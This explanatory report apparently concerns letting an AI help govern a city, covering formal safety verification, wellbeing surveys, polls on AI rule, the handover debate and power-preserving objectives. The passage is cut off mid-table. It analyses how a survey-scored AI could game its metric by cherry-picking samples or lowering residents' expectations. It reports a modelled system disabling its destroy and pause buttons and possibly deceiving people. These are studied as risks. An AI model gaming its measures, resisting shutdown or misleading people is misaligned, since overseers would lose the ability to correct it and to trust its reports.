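The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes to rely less on tests and to build systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. Such a system needs a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects of its actions are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

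Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, which engineers already write for robots and aircraft. A system must be able to satisfy a specification completely, unlike an objective to maximise. It then has no reason to push further, which avoids some of the trouble with Goodhart's law.

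A proof that a system is safe in a world model guarantees safety in the real world only if the model is accurate. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, then by a formula in the paper, the proof guarantees safety with a probability of at least 99.3% over a week, but only 69% over a year.

Critics focus on this dependence. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats soon. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, where engineers had verified that the software would run as designed but nobody had proved that the craft would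 land.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the position paper, argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. A safety proof may need only a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup system when they diverge. This works well for a machine with a safe state to return to, but a city has no such state. A forecast cautious enough to cover every way residents and neighbouring towns might react may be too vague to prove much about a budget.

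*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on it called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Those running it originally hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper, but they now consider timely international agreement on this less likely.

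The programme, which is due to end in 2027, now starts with cybersecurity. One of the good precedents in that field is seL4, a verified operating system core, which withstood sustained attacks in tests on real machines, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to take enormous human effort, but AI can now do much of the work. How the people affected should decide what a specification contains is still on Ammann's list of open problems, though, and better proof tools won't solve it.

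### What the council could prove

The table sorts some claims that the council might want to verify.

| Claim | What a proof would need | Provable in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above £1 million goes out without the council's signature | Verified payment software around the AI | Yes |
| The AI returns a budget within an hour, or last year's budget continues | A timer and a default | Yes |
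| This version never proposes cutting a clinic's funds by more than 10%, for any input up to a fixed size | A check of the network, or a cap on its output | Yes, though checking the network may cost too much |
| The chance of running out of reserves next year is below 1% | A world model that is right about next year | Only relative to the model |
| The AI is benevolent in every situation | A complete specification of benevolence and a correct model of every situation | No |

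Proofs can establish narrow properties of limited systems. These proofs can be valuable because, for example, a verified payment limit holds whatever the AI's objective is. But a system could respect every limit in the table and still neglect the residents, and adding more limits would not define benevolence.

Even for version B, the council could in principle prove that the budget never depends on the entry that records whether the council can dismiss the AI, provided the system is fixed and its inputs are limited in size. Leaving that entry out would be simpler. B could then tell that the council had gone only from other evidence, such as news reports or the absence of the council's usual letters. Withholding that evidence as well would make B's change of behaviour less likely, but would also deprive an honest system of information it needs to write a good budget.

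## What surveys of wellbeing measure

Even a system whose objective the council had verified would need information about how residents are doing. The earlier examples assumed wellbeing levels of 2, 5 and 8. In a real city, these levels would come from a survey, and the council would have to decide what to ask.

### The main instruments

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), it also asks how worthwhile people find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. Answers run from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely", and statisticians usually average the answers to each question separately. The life-satisfaction question lets people decide what matters in their lives, but their answers don't show what they had in mind.

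The *Cantril ladder*, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, asks people to imagine a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to pick the step they are on now. Researchers average these answers too. Because people compare their lives with the best life they can imagine, a resident who discovers new possibilities may pick a lower step even though nothing in her life has got worse.

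*Experience sampling* records feelings as they occur. A phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel and what they are doing, and researchers average the answers, so a two-hour commute counts for more than a five-minute treat. The method leaves out people's judgment of their lives as a whole. A person may find caring for a sick parent exhausting hour by hour and still never want to give it up. The Treasury guidance suggests using life satisfaction for lasting changes, such as a flooded home, and momentary measures for passing ones, such as a trip to the cinema. Neither is likely to detect the benefit of a slightly safer road, because people don't notice the accidents it prevents.

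Bhutan's *Gross National Happiness* index combines 33 indicators from nine areas of life, including health, education, use of time, culture and living standards. Each indicator has a threshold for what counts as enough. A person counts as happy if they have enough on indicators that carry at least 66% of the total weight. The index is

GNH = H + (1 − H) × A

H is the share of people who count as happy. A is the share of the indicators, by weight, on which the average person in the rest of the population has enough. In 2010, H was 40.9% and A was 56.6%, which gave an index of 0.743. The index covers much that a single question could miss, but a person who has enough of everything could fall below the threshold on a third of the indicators, by weight, without lowering the index.

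### Putting a price on life satisfaction

The Treasury weighs life satisfaction against money using the *WELLBY*, one point of life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. The 2021 guidance values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Raising someone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year is therefore worth £2,600. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* explains that the lower figure is meant to match the value officials already put on a year of life in full health. The upper figure comes from estimates of what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction.

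The price had not changed by mid-2026. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's main manual for judging public spending, refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the latest value. In June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She offered a meeting about improving the Green Book but announced no revision (Hansard, 2026).

The Scottish Government applies the method to moves from unemployment into work. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* cites a 2022 estimate that raising satisfaction in the least satisfied quarter of places to the UK average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion.

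Suppose the city has £9 million to spend for one year. It could pay for regular visits to 2,000 isolated residents, who rate their lives at about 4 and would gain 0.4 points on average. It could improve parks used by 10,000 residents, who rate their lives at about 7 and would gain 0.1 points. Or it could cut taxes, which would be worth £9 million to the people who pay them.

| Use of the money | WELLBYs | Value at £10,000 | Value at £13,000 | Value at £16,000 |
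|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 800 | £8.0m | £10.4m | £12.8m |
| Parks | 1,000 | £10.0m | £13.0m | £16.0m |
| Tax cut | – | £9.0m | £9.0m | £9.0m |

The parks rank above the visits at every price per WELLBY, because they yield 1,000 WELLBYs and the visits yield 800. The price matters only for the tax cut, which ranks above the visits at the low price and below them at the other two.

A WELLBY counts the same whoever gets it, so a system that adds up WELLBYs is computing the utilitarian sum. For money, the Green Book allows analysts to give more weight to gains for poorer groups. They divide the national median income by the group's median income, raise the result to the power 1.3, and multiply the group's gains by that number. If the tax cut went to households on half the median income, its weighted value would be about £22 million, more than that of either programme. The Green Book also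 warns that a single summary figure is not enough to judge an option's value for money, so an AI that simply maximised WELLBYs would be going against the advice of the government that adopted the measure.

### Relabelling the scale

The parks come out ahead of the visits on the assumption that a point is worth the same at 7 as at 4. The Treasury guidance acknowledges that wellbeing studies typically make this assumption. If a point gained at 4 is worth more than 1.25 times as much as a point gained at 7, the visits come out ahead instead.

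Rescaling survey answers can reverse even a comparison of two simple averages. Suppose one budget puts every resident at 6, while another puts half at 3 and half at 10. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the unequal budget has the higher average. If an analyst replaces each answer with its natural logarithm, the averages become 1.79 and 1.70, and the equal budget has the higher average. Taking logarithms keeps the answers in the same order, and that order may be all the survey has established.

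In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2016) argue that this problem is nearly universal in surveys with a few answer categories. People who call themselves "pretty happy" aren't all equally happy, so researchers often fit a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to each group's answers. In one example, 20% of group A are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In group B the shares are 28%, 53% and 19%. B's curve has a higher average (0.60 against 0.50), but it is also more spread out (a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59), so it puts a larger share of people at the very bottom.

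A scale that stretches the differences among unhappy people can therefore rank A higher. If x is happiness on the original scale, −e<sup>−cx</sup> is such a scale for any positive c. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has an average of

−e<sup>−cμ + c²σ²/2</sup>

When c is above about 1.75, A ranks higher. Bond and Lang prove that some relabelling reverses the ranking whenever two fitted curves of the same standard type have different spreads. In large samples, the spreads practically always differ. They conclude that relying heavily on such measures to guide policy is premature.

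They also note that their result can be read as one about social welfare functions. The average of the logarithms ranks budgets exactly as the geometric mean does. So someone who prefers the equal budget may think the survey scale is uneven, or may accept the scale and care more about people at the bottom. The council can't use the survey to determine which of these views it holds, and a council that adjusts for both could easily count the same concern twice.

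Some rankings stay the same however the scale is relabelled, and *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, a reply by Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, gives a test for them. In its simplest form, the council compares the share of residents above each point on the scale under each budget. If one budget's share is at least as large at every point, no relabelling can reverse the ranking. The two budgets above fail the test because the equal one has more people above 3 and the unequal one has more people above 6.

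A failure matters less if reversing a result would require a scale that nobody uses. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 people in the UK and US to space the answers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how they had understood the life-satisfaction scale. They scored unevenness from 0, where all gaps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole range. The average score was between 0.15 and 0.20, and about a third of people meant their gaps to be equal.

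They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling, but only about 25% could if the relabelling was no more uneven than the average person's scale. Within that limit, relabelling could reverse the sign of almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings.

By their measure, a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10 scores about 0.25, which is more uneven than the way people answer on average. But a much more even scale is enough to reverse the comparison between the two budgets. It reverses once each step from 3 to 6 counts for about 1.16 points and each step from 6 to 10 for about 0.87, and that scale scores only 0.04. Published findings are often large effects in large samples, while a council choosing between two decent budgets would more often face close comparisons like this one.

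Money values for changes in wellbeing are less robust than findings about whether something raises or lowers it. In American data that Kaiser and Lepinteur analysed, unemployed people placed themselves 0.66 steps lower on the Cantril ladder than otherwise similar people. Making up for this would take an extra $226,000 a year for someone on the median income, or between $186,000 and $312,000 under plausible relabellings of the scale. At the Treasury's price, a 0.66-point drop comes to only about £8,600. The American figure is so high because extra income barely changes people's answers, while the Treasury's price relies on health values and willingness to pay. The American method may overstate such sums, because some people use only a few numbers on the scale, which makes income look less important to wellbeing than it is (Barrington-Leigh, 2024).

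### People who use the numbers differently

Two residents who are equally satisfied with their lives may give different ratings, one a 7 and the other an 8. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, investigated this with *calibration questions*, whose true answer should be the same for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Their 3,358 respondents were online workers and not a representative sample. People who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own lives higher, and some people used much more of the scale than others. Correcting for these differences in scale use and for random error cut the variance in reported wellbeing by more than half.

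The correction barely changed how life satisfaction differed between demographic groups, though it changed several results for anxiety. Comparisons between the average satisfaction of large groups may therefore be fairly safe. Differences in how people use the scale are a much bigger problem for rules that favour the worst-off. A resident who reports a 2 may be miserable or may just tend to use low numbers, and a system that maximised the lowest score could end up serving whoever uses the lowest numbers. The council could not solve this by calibrating each resident once, because only about half of the variation in people's tendency to answer high or low persisted over about seven weeks.

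Changes in scale use also complicate the study of *adaptation*, the tendency of reported wellbeing to recover after a hardship. Suppose a tenant in a damp flat reports a 4 in her first year and a 6 in her third. She may feel better, she may have given up hoping for a dry flat, or she may now mean something different by a 6. Benjamin and colleagues warn that this kind of change in meaning can look like adaptation. Bond and Lang found a related problem when they compared disabled and non-disabled people. Their data ruled out the usual joint assumption that both groups use the scale in the same way and that their happiness follows a normal or lognormal curve. A system that treated the tenant's higher score as a real recovery would repair the damp flats last, because it would conclude that their tenants had got used to them.

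Some residents never answer. If a tenth of the city doesn't respond and is at 4, while everyone else is at 7, the survey gives an average of 7.0 but the true average is 6.7. Neither helping the missing tenth nor cutting their services would change the score. Statisticians can give more weight to respondents of the same age or district as the missing residents, but this works only if the two groups are alike. Household surveys also tend to miss people in hostels, prisons and care homes, and calibration questions can't correct for people who were never asked.

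### What the answers predict

The answers are still quite informative. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used data on about 700,000 people in Germany, the UK and Australia. It found that people's satisfaction with their home, relationship, job or health predicted whether they would move, separate, leave the job or go into hospital the following year. The chance of leaving fell in a fairly straight line as satisfaction rose. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of variables that included income, employment, education and marital status. Many of the margins were small, though. For moving house in Germany, the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the other variables 8.9%.

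The fairly straight line is some evidence that the steps on the scale are equal, although the chance of leaving a job may not rise evenly with misery. The main analysis follows changes within the same person, so it is weak evidence that one person's 7 equals another's. It also covers satisfaction with particular parts of life, not with life as a whole. Most importantly for the city, nobody was trying to raise the respondents' scores.

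### When the system can influence the answers

A system that the council judges by the survey would have a reason to raise the scores, and it could raise them more by selecting which answers to report than by building the parks. The parks would add 1,000 WELLBYs, which raises the average across 300,000 residents by about 0.003 points. If the council surveys 1,000 residents a year and their answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard error of 0.06, so the survey could not detect the parks' effect. But if the system could draw ten such samples and submit the one with the highest average, it would raise the reported average by about 0.1 points, even though every answer in the sample would be genuine. At the Treasury's price, this would look like £390 million of extra wellbeing, 30 times as much as the parks would produce.

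The system could also raise scores by holding the survey in the week after a festival. According to the Treasury guidance, life-satisfaction answers probably reflect a one-off event only if the survey follows very soon after it. The order of questions can also affect scores. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives lower when Gallup's interviewers had just asked them about politics.

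The system could also lower residents' expectations, for instance by sending them accurate news about how much worse things are in other towns. Questions about the darkness of circles would not detect the change, because residents would use numbers as before but judge their lives by a lower standard. *Vignettes*, in which people rate the lives of imaginary characters, might detect it, because someone who expects less from life would probably rate the characters' lives higher too. But Benjamin and colleagues report serious doubts about vignettes, including that readers may fill in missing details from their own circumstances. If the council scored the system on corrected answers, the system could also gain by influencing the calibration questions.

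Researchers have shown that answers to wellbeing surveys depend on timing, the surrounding questions and how people use numbers. None of these studies gave an optimiser control of a survey, so the claim that a governing AI would exploit these effects is an inference. It requires fairly few further assumptions if the system is capable and its score is the survey average, because the methods take little effort and some need no deception.

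Because satisfaction is linked to later behaviour, the council could partly check the survey against what residents do. If residents report that they are happier with their homes but keep moving out at the same rate, the council has reason to distrust the survey. It would need move-out records that the system can't alter. Even then, the system could pass the check by making it harder to move.

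## What people say about being governed by an AI

Wellbeing surveys cover how residents' lives are going, but not who they think should run the city. Residents may also care about who runs it, regardless of which clinics and parks they get.

### The polls

In 2021, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were against. The Collective Intelligence Project's polls in dozens of countries have found that people tend to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Both results may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI. The second result also doesn't show that people want chatbots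 to govern, since someone can trust a chatbot to explain a tax form without wanting it to set taxes.

A 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research came closer to asking about an AI ruler. It asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies present as good. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo summarises the answers in *Building an unpopular world* (2026).

| Position | Share of respondents |
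|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

People who didn't reject a future weren't necessarily in favour of it. Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and another 15% were unsure.

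One question described a life like that of a well-kept pet dog, in which AI would do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) paraphrases this life as blissful and free of material worries, but with little role or control. About two thirds of respondents rejected it. The comparison with a dog may have put some of them off. A question that described much the same comfort and idleness as the life of a retired aristocrat might well get a different answer.

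### How far the wording matters

Answers in the Blue Rose poll differ between questions that sound alike. The share who want humans to make all major decisions is 9 points higher than the share who reject a world run by superintelligent AI. Similarly, 58% would stop AI from advancing, but only 45% want no superintelligent agents at all. These gaps are much larger than the variation expected from chance, which is about 2 points either way for a result from a random sample of 2,000.

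CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This may not conflict with the poll about a stop button, which gave people no way to choose a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and economic growth. Respondents could call everything important, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up to keep people in charge.

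Pollsters can also have aims of their own. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the think tank ITIF called an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI a messaging document for the Democratic Party, because its last slide showed which rhetoric about AI wins the party support. This is a reason to read the later poll's wording carefully, though it doesn't show that the later poll is biased.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has lived under an AI ruler. People who reject a benevolent superintelligence may object to being ruled by it, or they may doubt that it would be benevolent. A pollster could separate these groups by asking those who said no whether they would change their minds if the AI had proved trustworthy, and then whether they would if voters could dismiss it. The second question would distinguish people who object only to an AI that voters can't dismiss from those who object even to one they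 can.

People may also prefer whatever they already have. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experience they like, and expected most people to refuse to plug in. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and whether they would want to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, only about half wanted to go. So the polls are good evidence that most Americans don't want to hand over power now, but weak evidence about how people would feel after living under an AI for twenty years. Even if a later survey found them content, that wouldn't show that the original objection had been a mistake.

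### The dispute over handover

In November 2026, bloggers and AI executives argued publicly about *handover*, the deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems. The blogger Scott Alexander defended it, treating the state as a provider of services that AI could take over as it takes over other services. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the most extreme of several versions he describes. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction, with an instruction such as "please arrange the world as you see fit".

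The comparison with a service fits some of what a city does. Few residents mind who programs the traffic lights, for example. But customers usually decide what to buy, while the people who set a city's budget decide what everyone gets and who pays for it. An AI that decides whether to have a council takes over the customer's role as well as the service, unlike one that collects the rubbish under a contract with the council.

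An essay published by the research organisation Forethought argues for handing over to AIs that are better than people at moral reflection. In replies to readers, its author stresses that people should do this only if they have guarantees that the AIs are wise and virtuous. Alexander's version has a similar condition. Both therefore assume that the AIs have been successfully verified, which tests of behaviour alone can't achieve.

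Readers of the Forethought essay found a further problem with the condition. Philosophers disagree about questions such as how to value future populations, so there are no agreed answers against which to check an AI's moral judgment. Another reader asked what would happen if the AI discovered that ordinary human values were mistaken. If it acted on this discovery, it would no longer be aligned with the people who had delegated to it, and if it didn't, its superior moral insight would be of little use.

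A third reader worried about capture, since whoever controls an AI's training can rewrite its values. The author replied that an AI under a company's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait until people had handed over power, and then change it. A guarantee about the AI's character at the handover would not prevent this.

Teslo doubts that anyone could show that an AI is benevolent, but her main objection would remain even if someone did. She can't see what democracy would mean after a handover to an AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to one. She thinks people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide.

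The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handover is deeply unwanted, but thinks its opponents have no stable alternative. He considers an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would keep people in charge by having AI monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this needs a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids handover and isn't at least as bad, which is to build no superintelligent AI. His argument is about systems far more capable than people. A city that uses a modest AI to plan its buses doesn't face this choice, because it can give the job back to people.

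Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected handing control to AI after the news site Axios reported that many people at his company favoured giving it some decision-making power. Axios stood by its report. According to Castro, Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He accepts AI that completes whole tasks, such as designing a drug, but wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors.

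Not everyone believed Amodei when he disavowed handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points to an old company slide, revealed during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He also argues that a company can't claim to respect democracy while building machines to replace people when nobody voted for that. This second argument stands whatever Amodei privately believes, since a society could lose control to AI without anyone having planned a handover. Mowshowitz, however, finds the denial consistent with everything else he knows Amodei to have said in public.

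### What self-government does to the objective

These disagreements affect what the council should write down. If being governed by one's own choices is part of wellbeing, a correct measure of welfare already includes the loss from handover. If wellbeing is pleasure, handover reduces it only by causing distress, which may fade.

Suppose that, leaving self-government aside, residents' lives would be worth 6 points under the council and 7.5 under an AI ruler, and that governing themselves is worth another k points to them. An objective that includes self-government favours the AI ruler if k is below 1.5. An objective based on pleasure sets k at zero, so it favours the AI ruler. On a desire theory, k varies between residents, since some want to govern themselves and others would be glad not to.

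No life-satisfaction survey can provide a value for k, because nobody has answered one while living under an AI ruler. If the council leaves the estimate to the system, the system will be deciding how much the main objection to its own rule counts. It could also lower the true value of k by persuading residents that politics is tedious.

Teslo and Amodei seem to want self-government treated as a *constraint*, a limit on what the system may do however much good it would achieve by crossing it, rather than given a larger k. A comfortable enough life would outweigh any k, however large, and Amodei's "never" rules out that exchange. Adding another term to the social welfare function can't express a constraint, because the system could trade that term off against the others. The council would have to write a separate rule, for instance that no budget may remove the council's power to dismiss the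 system.

One reader of the Forethought essay pointed out that most people already have almost no influence on their government, and might have more control over their own lives under a kind emperor than they do today. An AI ruler could leave residents free to choose their work, friends and homes, but they would lose the tiny share each of them has in collective decisions, such as whether the city has a clinic. Teslo's objection is about these shared decisions, so giving people more private freedom wouldn't answer it.

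### Measuring people's power

Heitzig and Potham have tried to write an objective that makes an AI preserve people's power to choose, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They define a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Their system needs only a world model and a model of how people would pursue each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. Unlike a system in an assistance game, it does not try to learn which goals people actually have.

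For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability C that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is then

I = log<sub>2</sub>(C<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + C<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

Ignoring delay, a resident who can reliably take a bus to any of three places, or stay at home, can attain any of four goals with certainty. Her power is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If the buses fail half the time, her probability of reaching each of the three places drops to 0.5 and her power falls to about 0.8 bits. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options over unreliable ones. Any exponent above 1 would do this, but the 2026 paper argues that 2 is a natural choice.

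To combine everyone's power into one score, the 2025 paper in effect uses

P = −log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>−I<sub>1</sub></sup> + 2<sup>−I<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

A resident with no bits of power adds 1 to the sum in brackets, a resident with one bit adds a half, and a very powerful resident adds almost nothing. The score rises when the sum falls, so the system raises it most by helping people with little power. The system adds up results over time, with a penalty for unevenness, and chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham limit the optimisation because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which a stronger optimiser could sacrifice.

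The formula was chosen partly to protect a person's last choice. If two residents each have one bit and the system takes one resident's bit away, no gain to the other can make up for it. With three residents, however, gains to the other two can. If each starts with two options, leaving one resident with a single option and giving the others five each lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.4, which raises the score. The 2026 paper has a parameter, set to 1 in this example, that multiplies each I in the exponents. Raising it strengthens the protection. To protect one resident's last choice against gains to all the others in a city of 300,000, the parameter would have to be at least 18.2.

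A small simulation tested the approach with one person, who was behind a locked door, and a robot that didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That is encouraging, but with only one person, the simulation didn't test what happens when one person's power conflicts with another's.

The approach also gives a system a reason to ask before acting. In one example from the later paper, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the system does best by asking for confirmation once. It doesn't keep asking, because a person whose orders are never carried out has no power either.

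### A vote counts for very little

The measure works less well for decisions that people make together. Suppose 200,001 residents vote on whether the city should choose plan A or plan B. To calculate one resident's power, the system treats the other 200,000 votes as coin tosses, because it doesn't assume it knows what anyone wants. That resident's vote then decides the outcome about once in 560 elections. The table applies the formula for individual power to this resident, ignoring delay.

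| Who decides | Chance of A if she wants A | Chance of B if she wants B | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| An AI ruler that has settled on A | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| A vote of the whole city | 50.09% | 50.09% | −0.995 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | −1 |

The formula scores the vote barely higher than a coin toss, and it scores an AI ruler with a fixed decision higher than both because more certain outcomes get higher scores. In this example, a system that maximised the residents' power would therefore have a reason to abolish the vote and announce the result itself. Even if the system could predict a landslide, the vote would only score as high as the ruler.

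Measuring what groups can achieve would help distinguish a vote from a ruler. With a vote, residents can get either plan by agreeing on it, so as a group they have one bit of power, compared with none under the ruler. Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that one could define power for groups this way, but their main formula counts only individuals. Someone would also have to decide which groups count and how much, since a majority's power can come at a minority's expense.

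### What the system might do to keep people powerful

Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their system might, as a side effect, give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them with less power. In a drought, for example, residents might save water only if they think their neighbours are saving it too. If few of them are, the system could tell everyone that most people are, and the reservoir might stay full. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system expects. The council would have to make the penalty large enough to outweigh the benefits of lying, which could be considerable.

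The system may also gain more power than the people it serves. Even if it publishes all its research, some of the findings may be useful only to it because nobody else can understand them.

The most serious problem for the city is that the system may resist being switched off. In the 2026 paper's model, the system can disable a pause button and a destroy button. In most settings, it disables the destroy button because pressing it would permanently end the system's help to people. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if it expects people to press either button too often or if its help adds too much to their power. According to the 2025 paper, the system leaves the destroy button working only if it estimates that people are very unlikely to use it.

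For a city, pressing the destroy button would mean dismissing the system. The council would then keep its power of dismissal only as long as the system didn't expect the council to use it, and that power would weaken as the city relied more on the system. A system with a revocable mandate could thus become a ruler while pursuing the objective the council wrote to keep people in charge.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. That defence depends on the measure being right, which the example of the vote gives reason to doubt. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach and for tests in large settings with real people. Until then, the council would be safer keeping the off switch out of the system's reach than relying on the objective to make the system leave it alone.

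## Experiments in which AI systems allocate for a group or work within its rules

Researchers have let AI systems set taxes, divide money and assign work, usually in simulations and sometimes among paid volunteers. An experiment can show how a particular system behaves when it pursues a particular score, which a theorem about proxies cannot.

### A tax schedule learned in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a simulated economy with four workers. The workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money, and some are much better at building than others. Each learns by trial and error how much work is worth the effort. A planner, also a learning system, sets income tax rates for each of ten tax years, and the workers get the revenue back in equal shares.

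The planner's objective is total income multiplied by equality. Equality is 1 minus the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Dividing this score by the number of workers gives the expected income of the poorer of two workers drawn at random, where the same worker may be drawn twice. In the earlier example, plan B, which gives every resident 5, scores 5 on this measure and ranks above plan A, which gives residents 2, 8 and 8 and scores 4.67. The measure therefore gives the worse-off more weight than the average does, but less than the minimum does.

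Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. The planner's learned schedule scored 16% higher than the formula. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%, so the score rose by about 31%.

In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tuned the formula's assumption about how earnings respond to tax, to help it score higher. The planner still scored 12% higher than the formula with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. The formula's weakness was that it treats each worker's reaction separately. When the planner raised a rate that only the best builder paid, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled workers earned less. A city that raises a tax on large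 employers could hurt their suppliers in the same way.

The simulated workers also learned to game the tax. Skilled workers alternated between years of high and low income, which moved more of their income into brackets with low rates. This was possible because the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes. If the rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 20% on the rest, someone who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 148 in total, while someone who earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next pays 108. The workers did not do this under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates only rise with income. Even with the gaming, the planner's results were the best of those compared.

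Zheng and colleagues then tried a learned schedule on people they hired online. It balanced equality and income about as well as the Saez formula did, so its clear advantage in the simulation didn't carry over. But it did better on another measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

The ranking of tax schedules in the simulation also depended on the measure. The Saez formula always beat the US schedule on the measure weighted towards low earners, but often lost to it on equality times income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking may not hold if people respond in ways the model leaves out. The simulated workers couldn't emigrate, hide their income or vote the planner out.

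Residents might also want to know why they pay what they pay, but Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain the learned rates intuitively. They regard the results as a first step that is not ready for real use. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also does not endorse using what its simulation learned in actual policymaking.

### Rules that win votes

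The council could avoid choosing a social welfare function by having the system seek residents' votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this with a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same amount, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Players decide how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among them.

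The table compares three rules that people designed. It assumes that the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the poorer players each put in both of their coins.

| How the rule divides the fund | Payout to each poorer player | Payout to the rich player | Rich player's total | Her total if she gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
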